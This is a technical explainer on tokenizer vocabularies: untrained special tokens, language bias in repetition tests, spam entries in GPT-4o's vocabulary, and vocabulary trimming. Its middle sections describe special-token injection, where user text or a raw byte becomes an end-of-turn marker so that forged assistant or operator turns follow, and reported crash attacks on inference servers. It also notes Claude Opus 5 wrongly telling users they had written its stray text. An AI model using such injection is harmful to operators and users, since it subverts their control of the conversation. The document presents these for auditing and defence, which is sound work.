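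As a second check, the auditor can compare the average loss on a few hundred ordinary texts with zero, one and two markers, always over the same text tokens. A much higher loss under the current setting confirms a fault. A small difference proves little, since doubling the marker raises Llama 3.1 8B's loss by only 0.02 and Mistral's loss is lower without its usual marker. A missing or doubled marker could also affect the tests of suspect entries, so this check should come before them.

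### Special tokens that the base model never learned

Many base models, which have learned only to continue text, include special tokens for later use. Jamba is an extreme case, with 1,542 untrained special tokens. A developer who turns a base model into a chat model can assign such a token a meaning, for example the end of a speaker's turn. Whether this works depends on whether fine-tuning updates the token's input and output rows. Some fine-tuning methods save resources by keeping all input and output rows fixed and training only small additions to the layers between them.

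If the marker's input row stays fixed, it has at most a random direction that carries no useful information for the later layers, and weight decay may have shrunk the row to almost zero. The later layers then have to learn the marker's meaning from a poor signal.

Fixed output rows cause a different problem. The output rows of untrained tokens drift together during training, so they end up almost identical. For two such tokens *a* and *b*, the ratio of their probabilities is

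p_a / p_b = exp((u_a − u_b) · h)

If the rows differ by a vector of length 0.01 and *h* has length 50, the exponent is at most 0.5, so one token can be at most 1.65 times as probable as the other. Fine-tuning can change *h* and so raise the scores of all the unused tokens together, but it can hardly raise the end-of-turn token above the others, so the others take probability from it. A model that can't produce its end-of-turn token keeps writing until it reaches a length limit.

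Training the rows removes this obstacle, because the update to a correct token's output row is largest when the model gives the token almost no probability. Each example conversation also contains the markers several times. A developer can check for problems in four steps:

1. List every special token that the chat template uses.
2. Compare its rows in the base model with those of reserved tokens that nobody uses.
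3. Confirm that fine-tuning changes the rows that looked untrained.
4. Measure the probability of the end-of-turn marker at the end of several hundred reference answers.

The last step checks whether the model produces the marker where it should, which avoids the false alarm that a repetition prompt can cause. BOS and markers that only introduce a user's message need an input test instead, because the model never has to write them.

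### Special tokens in user text

Special tokens have names, typically short words in unusual brackets. Many tokenizers search a text for these names before splitting it, and replace each name with its reserved ID. Willison (2024) reports in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

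If a user's message contains the name of an end-of-turn marker, the tokenizer may convert it into a real end-of-turn marker. The model receives the same ID as when the application inserts the marker, so it cannot directly tell the two apart. The user could then add text that looks like an answer from the assistant or an instruction from the operator. A user can also trigger the conversion by accident, for instance by pasting in a chat model's documentation.

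To test whether user text can produce special tokens, an auditor puts the name of each special token, including the reserved ones, in an ordinary sentence and runs it through the same programs as a real user message. The auditor then compares the special IDs in the final input with those for the same sentence without the name. If there is an extra one, the system fails the test. A safe system splits the name into several ordinary tokens, and the model can still discuss it as text.

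Testing the tokenizer alone is not enough, because the application may filter the text first or use different settings. Web pages, uploaded files and any other text that enters the input need the same test, including earlier messages that the application stores as text and tokenizes again.

A safe design tokenizes user text with special-token recognition turned off and inserts the actual special tokens by ID. Deleting special-token names from user text is less reliable, because a deletion can join the surrounding characters into another such name.

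A special token can enter the input even if nobody types its name. StarCoder2's tokenizer, for example, replaces the byte 0xF1 with the end-of-text marker, which a filter that searches for token names can't prevent. In UTF-8, this byte begins the characters numbered 0x40000 to 0x7FFFF, which are unassigned but which a program may still accept as valid text. The auditor should therefore test at least one unassigned character for each possible first byte and check the tokenizer's output for special token IDs.

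### Crashes in the software that runs models

Special tokens in user text can also crash the program that runs the model. *Token Injection* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, demonstrated this with text-only requests to models that also accept images or video. The software treated special tokens in the text as control signals and looked for data that the request didn't contain.

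| Software | Outcome | Response to their August 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | One request crashes the engine | Fixed |
| TensorRT-LLM | One request corrupts the internal state, and the next crashes a GPU worker | None |
| Ollama | One request crashes the engine | None |

One running copy of such software can serve hundreds of users, so a crash may cut off all of them. Ding and colleagues also reported the problem to the developers of SGLang and Hugging Face's TGI, who had not responded. The developers of MLX, who also received a report, did not consider it a vulnerability. The problem affected several commercial services too. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia fixed it in their services, while Meta classified it as a fault that harms only the sender.

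For vLLM, an auditor should rely on the version number. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the fault affects versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0. The entry rates the fault as medium severity (6.5 out of 10), with a high impact on availability and none on data confidentiality or integrity. vLLM's own advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-hpv8-x276-m59f* (2026) reproduces, covers any installation that serves a vision-language model and accepts raw user text through an OpenAI-compatible interface.

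The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025) also mentions manipulated inference. Ding and colleagues built a tool to search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, but it found none. They caution that this doesn't rule out such a flaw, because they tested the systems only from outside.

Hugging Face's tokenizer software has a built-in protection against special tokens in user text. Ding and colleagues report that about 0% of open models use it, and that the serving software fails to start when it is on. They don't give the count behind the 0% figure. Until that changes, the application itself has to handle special tokens in user text.

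These crashes come from a fault in the serving program and don't depend on how well the model learned the tokens, so neither inspecting the model's weights nor running a repetition test can reveal the fault. An auditor can look for it by running the user-text test on a separate copy of the system and then checking whether the copy still answers ordinary requests.

### Claude Opus 5 and "see the below —"

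In late July 2026, users found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered short, unfinished messages, such as "see the below —", with long, unrelated text. The replies included stories, instructions and what looked like other people's prompts. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a LessWrong post, publicized the behavior. Its title suggests a glitch token, but the message consists of ordinary words and punctuation.

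The most systematic measurements come from a blog, Austin's Nerdy Things, in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026). Its author had Claude make 649 calls to the model through Amazon's Bedrock service and another 720 through Anthropic's own interface. Claude also drafted the analysis, which a model from OpenAI then reviewed. In a comparison of short messages without a system prompt, the average length of the reply varied widely:

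| Message | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `hi` | 34 |

In Markdown, a plain-text format, `##` starts a heading and `---` draws a dividing line, while `--` does neither. Ten identical messages of three dashes drew replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens. Some replies began mid-word, continuing the user's last characters. For instance, one reply to a file header ending in "post" began with "_id". But when an ordinary sentence broke off mid-word, the model pointed out the missing text in all twelve attempts.

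Without a system prompt, three dashes produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts on Anthropic's interface. This happened in none of 24 attempts with a prompt that told the model it was chatting with a user, but in 9 of 12 with the shorter prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The dashes were the same each time, so the cause seems to be how the model interprets the message rather than a poorly learned vocabulary entry. Some of the blog's other comparisons used only four calls and are much weaker evidence.

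The usual explanation is that Opus 5 treated the message as an unfinished user turn and continued it, as a base model would. The replies that continue the user's characters fit this explanation well. In about 1% of responses, the model also wrote a marker for its own reasoning in the middle of a reply, and in two cases it then treated its preceding text as a message from the user. This is still a conjecture about the model's internal state. When users asked about a strange reply, Opus 5 claimed that they had written it, but a model's account of its own output is poor evidence. The blog's author withdrew several other hypotheses after testing them, including one that the replies exposed part of the service's message template.

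Some users thought the replies contained leaked conversations. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) considers this very unlikely but can't disprove it. The replies he got drew on details Claude had saved about him, and even the supposed user messages contained many of Claude's habitual phrases.

One commenter on the LessWrong post reproduced the behaviour about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on the Claude website but succeeded through the API. Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August and suspects that Anthropic changed something. Anthropic had not commented publicly when he wrote.

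Tang and colleagues cite LessWrong posts as evidence of glitch tokens in Claude Opus 5. If those posts are the reports discussed here, they don't support the claim, because nobody has traced the behaviour to a particular vocabulary entry.

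## Telling an untrained token from a language bias

A model can fail the repetition test on a foreign word even when the word's token is well trained. Land and Bartolo observed that some models are so biased towards one language, such as English, that they consistently translate the word instead of repeating it. The original token then gets a very low output probability, and the test classifies it as under-trained. Land and Bartolo consider the weights a better guide than the prompts in such cases, but they don't report how often these cases occurred.

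The problem matters most when the suspected tokens are mainly non-English words. Most of the under-trained entries in Llama 2 come from long non-English words, such as the Czech " Portály" ("portals") and the Dutch " Mediabestanden" ("media files"). Gemma's include " stockbilder" and " stockfotos", two translations of "stock photos". A model biased towards English could plausibly translate any of these.

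### What a translated answer shows

If the rest of the prompt gives no clue to the meaning, translating " Mediabestanden" correctly as "media files" would rule out an untrained token and point to a language bias. The model receives the word as a single ID, which doesn't show that it begins with "media". The meaning therefore has to come from the entry's input row, which can only carry it if the entry occurred in training.

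Wu and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat the Dutch word "Mediabestanden", and it output the unrelated phrase "hello world". That phrase is the standard example of a string in programming lessons, so the model may have produced the most familiar string it had learned.

One odd answer would be weak evidence, but other results support the same conclusion. Land and Bartolo selected " Mediabestanden" because its input row was among the shortest in the vocabulary, which a language bias would not explain. The token then failed their test in both the 7B and the 70B model.

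An unrelated answer doesn't prove that an entry is untrained, because the model may have misinterpreted the request. The model may also translate an entry that it has only partly learned, if the entry occurred often enough for the model to pick up its rough meaning but too rarely for the model to reproduce it. An answer such as "pictures" or "documents" would suggest partial learning.

The wording of the test also affects how often a model translates an entry. Land and Bartolo's question about an entry's meaning invites a translation, but their prompts full of exact copies don't. Their test flags an entry only if it fails every prompt, so a language bias probably causes few false alarms. It is likely to cause more in tests that make a single plain request.

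### A short test sequence

An auditor can separate the two causes with three checks. These are based on how tokenizers and embedding rows work, but have no measured error rate. The auditor should run the same checks on a few common words from the same language that are also single vocabulary entries. If the model translates those too, it has a general language bias.

**1. Repeating the prompt in the token's own language**: For " Mediabestanden", the auditor writes the whole request in Dutch, including any examples. If the model now copies the word, the English prompt caused the failure. If it still answers with something unrelated, a preference for English is a less likely explanation.

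**2. Splitting the token into smaller pieces.** The auditor replaces the single ID with several IDs that decode to the same text, for example "Media", "best" and "anden", if the vocabulary has them. The pieces should be common in other words, because BPE vocabularies also contain under-trained fragments. An auditor who can only send text can change the spacing before the word, but has to check that this changes the tokenization.

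| Answer to the single entry | Answer to the same text in pieces | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | Correct translation | Language bias |
| Unrelated | Copy or correct translation | The model has not learned the entry |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | The prompt, or a model that copies poorly |
| Correct translation | Copy | The model knows the meaning but reproduces the single entry poorly |

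The third row isn't evidence that the word's rarity is the cause, because a model can copy a word without having learned its meaning, as GPT-J did with Rumbelow and Watkins's nonsense strings.

**3. Compare the probabilities of the original and its translation.** This check requires access to the model's output probabilities. If the translation has several tokens, the auditor multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. For "media files" this gives

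p(media files) = p(media) · p(files | media)

A common English phrase can be more probable than a rare Dutch word for reasons that have nothing to do with the prompt. The auditor therefore also measures the translation's probability after an unrelated word, x₀, in place of the suspect entry x, and divides:

R = p(translation | prompt with x) / p(translation | prompt with x₀)

A large R means that the entry itself makes the translation more probable. Suppose "media files" has a probability of 0.00001 after the unrelated word. The two causes could then give results like these:

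| Case | Probability of the original | Probability of "media files" | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language bias | 0.005 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 63,000 |
| Entry not learned | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 2 |

In both cases the original's probability is below Land and Bartolo's 1% limit, so their test alone wouldn't distinguish them. The auditor should add up the probabilities of close variants, such as "Media files" and "media file". A speaker of the language should choose the translations before the test, because it is easy to see a connection in almost any answer afterwards.

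### Why models drift between languages

Translating a word in a repetition test is one case of language confusion, in which a model writes in a language other than the one the user asked for or wrote in. Language confusion can affect a single word, a sentence or the whole answer.

The way models process other languages may be part of the explanation. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models non-English prompts that had one correct next word, and decoded the models' intermediate layers as if each were the last. In the middle layers, the English version of the answer was more probable than the version in the prompt's language. This reversed only in the final layers. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English than to other languages.

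If this is right, a model that reads a well-learned Dutch word first maps it to something close to its English meaning and then has to convert that back to Dutch. A failure in the last step would produce "media files". This link is an inference, because the experiment was not about under-trained entries.

Sampling can also cause a switch to the wrong language. Suppose the next token is either a word in the right language, with a probability of 0.99, or its English equivalent, with 0.01. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the odds, reducing them from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the English word appears 9% of the time. The risk also grows with the length of the answer. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a switch, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of containing one. Every later token then depends on the foreign word, so the model is more likely to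 continue in that language.

Marchisio and colleagues (2024) built the first benchmark for the problem, covering 15 languages, in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. Llama's instruction-tuned models and Mistral's models were especially prone to it, and even the best models sometimes answered in the wrong language. Base models and models tuned mainly on English instructions had more trouble than others, and high temperatures and complex prompts made the confusion worse. Examples in the prompt and multilingual tuning reduced it but did not eliminate it.

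Tuning and prompting don't normally change the vocabulary, so these results show that much of the problem can have other causes. The vocabulary may still contribute, for example because some languages need more tokens for the same text, which gives a model more chances to switch languages. Measuring this effect would require training models on the same data with different vocabularies and comparing how often they switch.

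The software that runs a model can also cause language confusion. In late 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, reported answers that switched languages partway through. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account of an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team, attributes these reports to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from. OpenAI estimated that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions and prepared a fix.

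In the published example, an English explanation of some program code ends with a Korean sentence. The sentence makes sense and continues the explanation by describing how to change the code. The model evidently processed the meaning correctly, as in a correct translation.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault with a different symptom. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer to an English question might contain the Thai word for "hello", for example. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It didn't affect customers who used the models through other companies' platforms.

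The models that produced the Thai word worked normally on other platforms with the same vocabulary and weights, though an auditor who saw only the word might have suspected the vocabulary. When a closed model produces foreign words, it is worth sending the same prompt through another provider, if there is one, before testing individual tokens. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

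### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

GPT-4o's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases from advertisements for gambling and pornography. Land and Bartolo noticed some of them in 2024, including " 天天中彩票APP", roughly "win the lottery every day app". These entries are well suited to distinguishing a poorly learned token from a language bias, because the vocabulary also contains many ordinary Chinese words to compare them with.

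The most detailed study is *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Six experts from fields including Chinese linguistics and computer science labelled every vocabulary entry that contained at least three Chinese characters, more than 1,600 in all. They called an entry polluted if its content was undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese.

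| Category | Entries | Share of long Chinese entries |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Odd phrases | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | 14 | 0.8% |
| Total | 773 | 46.6% |

The labels require some judgement. "青青草" means "green grass", and the experts counted it as adult content only after a web search showed that it was also the name of a pornographic app. "免费视频" ("free video") is on the list too, although it could appear on a harmless page. The exact share of gambling and pornography is uncertain. The blog post *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) cites just over 23% from the conference version of the study, while the August 2025 version gives more than 40%.

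Other vocabularies had far fewer such entries. Zhang and colleagues counted 48 in recent Qwen models, 17 in DeepSeek-V3 and none in GPT-4. They used a specially tuned language model to label other developers' vocabularies, so small differences between those counts don't mean much. Later OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, also use GPT-4o's vocabulary.

The researchers tested whether the models understood these entries by asking them to explain and repeat both polluted and ordinary Chinese entries. DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations, and a repetition counted as correct only if it matched the entry exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

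| Model | Explains ordinary entries | Explains polluted entries | Repeats ordinary entries | Repeats polluted entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

A general preference for English can't explain these results, because GPT-4o repeated 96% of the ordinary Chinese entries but only 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of the polluted phrases. Its older vocabulary doesn't contain them as single entries, so it splits them into smaller pieces. This comparison resembles the splitting check, although the two models also differ in other ways.

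The results of the explanation task are harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo also explained polluted phrases less well than ordinary ones, by 13.9 percentage points, even though it had no trouble repeating them. Some of the phrases are obscure or meaningless, so part of GPT-4o's 44.3-point gap probably comes from their content rather than how well the model learned the entries.

The results also show that a polluted entry can still be trained. GPT-4o could repeat more than half of the polluted entries. An auditor who finds spam in a vocabulary should test each entry, since the strings alone don't show whether the model has learned them.

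The failures have two competing explanations. OpenAI may have removed the spam after building the vocabulary but before training the model. Zhang and colleagues favour another explanation, that the spam remained in the first stage of training but was missing from the later stages that turned the model into an assistant. They observed that a polluted entry in the input tends to produce other polluted entries in the output. This fits their explanation better, because a model that had never seen the phrases could not have learned which ones belong together.

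As a brief check, Zhang and colleagues looked at a Chinese news page in mC4, a public collection of web text. Most of the page was normal, but its beginning and end were full of spam, and one gambling phrase from GPT-4o's vocabulary appeared 67 times. This shows how such phrases can end up side by side in training text. But one page from a public collection can't show what OpenAI used, and they describe their explanation as an assumption.

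### Gambling phrases in ChatGPT and Codex answers

In 2026, users began reporting Chinese gambling phrases in answers from OpenAI's models, although their requests didn't mention gambling. The usual account of glitch tokens deals with tokens in the input, so it doesn't explain these phrases in the output.

Many of the reports involve tool calls, in which a model writes a structured command for another program to run. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 posted a log in which Codex tried to edit a file. It wrote the tool's name repeatedly, mixed with lottery slogans and fragments of Thai and other languages, instead of a working command. Another user in the thread posted a log from 20 February 2026 in which GPT-5.3-Codex did something similar after a normal answer in Japanese. That user saw Chinese text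 only in long conversations, and saw none when an earlier version of Codex did the same task.

OpenAI's support account replied that it could see the Chinese characters in the second log but didn't give a cause. It later asked for the identifiers of affected requests.

A developer who used GPT-5.2 had the same problem in a customer-facing program. According to *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, the model repeated a tool's name until the developer restarted the server. The model had not searched the web, and its system prompt contained no Chinese. The developer had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and turned off parallel calls, and could no longer reproduce the fault after removing both settings. The developer also posted the log in the Codex thread, so the two accounts are not independent.

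*5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* reports similar strings from GPT-5.4 in a program that handles insurance data, also with parallel calls off. Other reports don't involve an obvious failed tool call:

- In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a scheduled task finished normally, but what looked like internal status data and a lottery phrase followed its report.
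- A thread on OpenAI's forum (2026), active in November, concerns a gambling string at the end of an automatically generated chat title.
- Pinheiro received a phone notification on 16 October with three Chinese characters that can refer to an online lottery, although the conversation was in Portuguese.

The logs contain signs of both language confusion and spam. In the first Codex log, a tool call begins with the English word "Commentary". Later in that log, the Telugu word for "comment" appears with the English ending "ary" attached. In the Japanese user's log, the Armenian word for "commentary" follows the tool's name. These look like translations of a label that belongs in the command, so the model apparently produced the right label in the wrong language. The lottery slogans beside them have no such connection to the task.

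At least one slogan in the GPT-5.2 log, " 天天中彩票APP", matches an entry that Land and Bartolo found in GPT-4o's vocabulary, including the leading space. If the model produced it as a single token, the entry is unlikely to be completely untrained, because models learn not to output untrained entries. But the log contains only text, so the model could also have assembled the phrase from smaller tokens.

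Another clue is that the phrases often appear between the tool's name and the word "json", which names the data format. Perhaps the model should have written a special token there, but a setting or fault prevented it, and an unsuitable entry became the most probable choice. This would fit the developer's experience with the two settings, and Tibo's account shows that limits on sampling can make a model produce faulty output. The explanation is still conjecture, and it doesn't obviously account for the chat title or the notification.

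Users have proposed other causes, including tuning on polluted data, secret advertising and an attack on OpenAI. None of the reports contains evidence to decide between them. According to Pinheiro, OpenAI's support staff publicly acknowledged a problem with foreign-language strings in scheduled Codex tasks on 24 July. He also notes that nobody has shown that the spam entries in the vocabulary cause these outputs, or that the incidents share a cause.

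Anyone who encounters such an output should save the request identifier, the exact model version, the conversation length and all sampling and tool settings. Token IDs, if the service provides them, are especially useful because they show whether the phrase was one vocabulary entry or several. Repeating the request while changing one tool setting at a time can then test whether those settings affect the output.

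## Measuring and recovering the wasted capacity

An unused entry uses storage, because its rows stay in the weight file, and computation, because the model scores every entry each time it picks the next token. It also takes the place of another string that might have let some texts be encoded in fewer tokens. The wasted storage and computation are minor when training missed only a few hundred entries, but they matter much more when a small model with a multilingual vocabulary serves only one or two languages.

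### What under-trained entries cost Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 8B has 128,256 entries, 4,096 numbers per row, and separate tables for input and output:

128,256 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 1.05 billion parameters

This is about 13% of the model. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 of its entries as under-trained:

556 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 4.6 million parameters

These entries account for about 0.06% of the model. At two bytes per parameter, deleting them would save 9 MB out of 16 GB.

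The 556 entries also add little computation. For each generated token, scoring all 128,256 output rows takes about 525 million multiplications, or 7% of the total work if one ignores attention over earlier text. The 556 entries account for 2.3 million of those multiplications, or 0.03% of the total work.

The vocabulary takes up a larger share of the weights in smaller models, but the waste is still modest. In models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, the vocabulary tables typically hold 41% of the stored bytes. If 1.23% of the vocabulary were under-trained, as in Gemma 2B, about 0.5% of such a model would be wasted.

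### The vocabulary tax

A company that serves customers in Thai and English has no use for rows that represent Russian or Korean words, however well the model has learned them. Singkul calls the share of a model's bytes in such rows the vocabulary tax. For a model M and a set of languages L, it is

tax(M, L) = (1/B) · Σ_j b_j · |R| / V

where B is the stored size of the model, b_j is the size of table *j*, V is the number of rows in each table, and |R| is the number of entries that the deployment doesn't need. For example, Thai and English text can't use 28.8% of the rows in Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B. The tables make up about 41% of the file, so the tax is 0.41 × 0.288, or about 12%.

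Across 1,244 models, the median tax for Thai and English was 4.4% below 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1% above 8 billion. Small models pay more because the tables grow in proportion to the row length, while the layers between them grow with its square. Individual models can be far above the median:

| Model | Stored size | Tax for Thai and English, by writing system | Tax if only entries seen in 15,000 lines of Thai stay |
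|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.54 GB | 21.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.50 GB | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.00 GB | 10.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.06 GB | 8.8% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.25 GB | 18.8% | 47.5% |

Gemma 4 E2B has a high tax for its size because it stores extra vocabulary tables for its individual layers. The last column describes a deployment that handles little English, since the sample was Thai text with some English words. The tax also depends on the languages chosen. Adding Chinese to Thai and English lowers it from 11.9% to 5.0% for Qwen3 0.6B, because Chinese strings fill much of that model's vocabulary.

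The tax measures bytes on disk. Removing unused entries can save less working memory than that, because some programs load an input row only when the text contains its entry. These programs still have to read the whole output table for every generated token.

### Which entries to keep

The two tax columns correspond to two rules for deciding which entries to keep. Under the script rule, an entry stays if all its characters belong to the deployment's writing systems or to a shared group such as punctuation. Special tokens, byte entries and digits also stay. So do Latin letters, because text in every language contains names, links and loanwords written in them. When Singkul left Latin out, Thai text lost between 3.5% and 6.6% of its tokens in seven of the eight vocabularies he tested.

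The corpus rule starts from the entries that pass the script rule and keeps only those that occur in a sample of the deployment's own text, along with special tokens and single characters. The tokenizer can still encode any word, but a word that needed a removed entry now takes several tokens.

Naively applying the corpus rule damages a BPE tokenizer. In the toy vocabulary, the rule keeps "fez" but removes the leftover fragment "fe". Without "fe", the tokenizer can no longer build "fez", so its row takes up space but no text can reach it. Across 22 languages and four tokenizers, a median of 828 kept entries (5.0%) became unreachable this way.

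Singkul's remedy is to add back the two parts of every kept entry, then the parts of those parts, and so on. This increases the number of rows by a median of 5.9%. Purason and colleagues avoid the same problem by removing only entries that aren't used to build a longer one, starting with the rarest. Their method can't remove "fe" until it has removed "fez".

### Checking that the encoding stays the same

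To test the script rule, Singkul trimmed five tokenizers to Thai and English and compared each with its untrimmed version. The test used 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 21 languages and 4,000 Thai social media posts. The trimmed tokenizers produced the same tokens as the untrimmed ones for every Thai text and every sentence in the 14 languages with Latin script. Text in the removed scripts still decoded correctly but took up to 7.2 times as many tokens.

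Trimming renumbers the entries, so comparing the output of the original and trimmed tokenizers requires a list that maps each new ID to its old one. An auditor can check any trimmed model by tokenizing text in the intended languages with both versions, translating the IDs, and looking for differences.

Trimming a vocabulary based on a sample corpus can't guarantee identical tokens, because new text will contain entries that the sample didn't. The re-split rate is the share of original tokens that the trimmed tokenizer fails to reproduce. The usual check underestimates this rate because it counts only tokens whose own entries were removed and misses those whose entries remain but can no longer be produced. For German text in Qwen's tokenizer, the check gave 2.4% when the true rate was 7.1%.

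*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small text-classification model, shows that new text can use entries missing from the sample, even on the same task. The training texts use 12,999 of the 50,368 entries. The test texts use another 1,314, which account for 1.1% of the test tokens. Keeping every entry from both sets left all the model's decisions unchanged, but the entries that future text will use can't be collected in advance.

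### What trimming does to a model's answers

Even if the input stays the same, trimming changes the output probabilities slightly. The model now divides all the probability among the kept entries K:

p'_i = p_i / Σ_k∈K p_k

If the removed entries had 5% of the probability, each kept entry becomes 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as probable. The kept entries' ranking by probability doesn't change.

Singkul measured the effect on six models of up to 3 billion parameters in 11 languages, using bits per character, a version of the loss that can be compared across tokenizations. Under the script rule, bits per character changed by less than 1% in every case, and the median model continued all of its test texts exactly as before.

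In the 68 cases with a predicted re-split rate below 1%, the corpus rule removed a median of 89.7% of the rows and raised bits per character by at most 2.0%, and typically about 91% of the continuations stayed the same. A sample that was too small could cause severe damage, as in one English model that got 23.3% worse with a sample of 4,000 lines.

A lower loss after trimming doesn't mean the model has improved. SmolLM3's bits per character fell by up to 13.8%, apparently because the original gave a lot of probability to entries that never occur in the target language. Its accuracy on reading questions did not rise, but these questions are a weak test because all six models scored close to chance. Singkul didn't test larger models or ask people to judge the answers.

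Bogoychev, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Ups and Downs of Large Language Model Inference with Vocabulary Trimming*, found more changes. They gave 50 questions in four languages to BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with 250,680 vocabulary entries, and counted the answers that differed from the untrimmed model's. In English, at most 3 answers changed. In Chinese, 16 to 22 changed when they filtered entries by script, and 11 to 17 when they kept only the entries found in a sample of Wikipedia text. Their script filter for Chinese removed most Latin entries, which may explain part of the difference from Singkul's results. A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, and they had no reference answers to check against.

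They also found that even when they kept only the few thousand entries that the answers used, the two smaller BLOOM models ran only about 20% faster on an ordinary processor. The 7-billion-parameter models ran 5–10% faster, and there was no gain on a graphics processor. The company SqueezeBits, whose work Singkul cites, reported that response time fell by 15–21% for Gemma 3 1B, so the result may depend on the model and hardware. The memory savings were clearer. For Bulgarian, filtering by script cut the vocabulary table of the smallest BLOOM, a 2.10 GB model, from 0.90 GB to 0.09 GB.

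Some models can lose more of their vocabulary because they never needed much of it. *OpenBA-V2* (2024) trimmed a Chinese-English model that its developers had trained with a multilingual vocabulary of about 260,000 entries, many of which hardly occurred in the training text. They counted how often each entry occurred in that text, which few outside developers could do, and kept the most frequent ones.

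Trimming has also worked well on multilingual models for narrower tasks. *An Efficient Multilingual Language Model Compression through Vocabulary Trimming* (2023) reports that models trimmed to one language kept their accuracy on tasks such as answering questions, and that some improved when trimmed before fine-tuning. *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports no measurable loss from keeping only the 40,000 most frequent entries for each language.

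### Does removing rare entries improve training?

Developers of translation systems have long removed rare entries before training, partly hoping to improve translations. Cognetta, Hiraoka and colleagues tested this practice on German-to-English models in *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation* (2024). Their tokenizer first splits text normally, then breaks every entry below a chosen frequency into its parts. It keeps all its merge rules, so no entries become unreachable.

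With the best vocabulary size, 6,000 entries per language, 14 of 16 trimmed versions scored lower than the original. The original scored 34.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and most of the 14 lost 0.2 to 0.3 points. The other two gained at most 0.07. Trimming helped a little when the original vocabulary was too large. With 10,000 entries per language, every trimmed version improved, by up to 0.37 points, but none reached the score of the untrimmed 6,000-entry model.

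The experiment used small models and one translation task, but it gives no reason to expect that deleting rare entries alone will improve a model. Trimming also made the text longer, by up to 16% with the best vocabulary, because shorter, more common pieces replaced longer, rarer ones.

### How many tokens the same text needs

A vocabulary that wastes little for one group of users can need many more tokens for another group's text. Singkul found that only 0.5% of GPT-2's rows are useless for Thai and English text, compared with 35% of Gemma's. But GPT-2 needs 8.3 times as many tokens for a Thai sentence as for its English translation, because it has hardly any Thai entries and splits Thai words into small pieces. Gemma needs 1.5 times as many.

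The ratio is known as the tokenization premium. For parallel texts x_i in language L and in English, it is

P(L) = Σ_i tokens(x_i in L) / Σ_i tokens(x_i in English)

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured it on news articles with professional translations. These are some of his results for the tokenizers of current models:

| Language | Mistral Tekken | OpenAI o200k | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
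|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.84 | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 2.63 |
| Khmer | 14.32 | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 8.50 |

Most providers charge by the token, so a French request costs 31% to 58% more than the same request in English. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much content in French as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens would hold in English. Part of the difference comes from the French translations being 18% longer in characters, rather than from the vocabulary.

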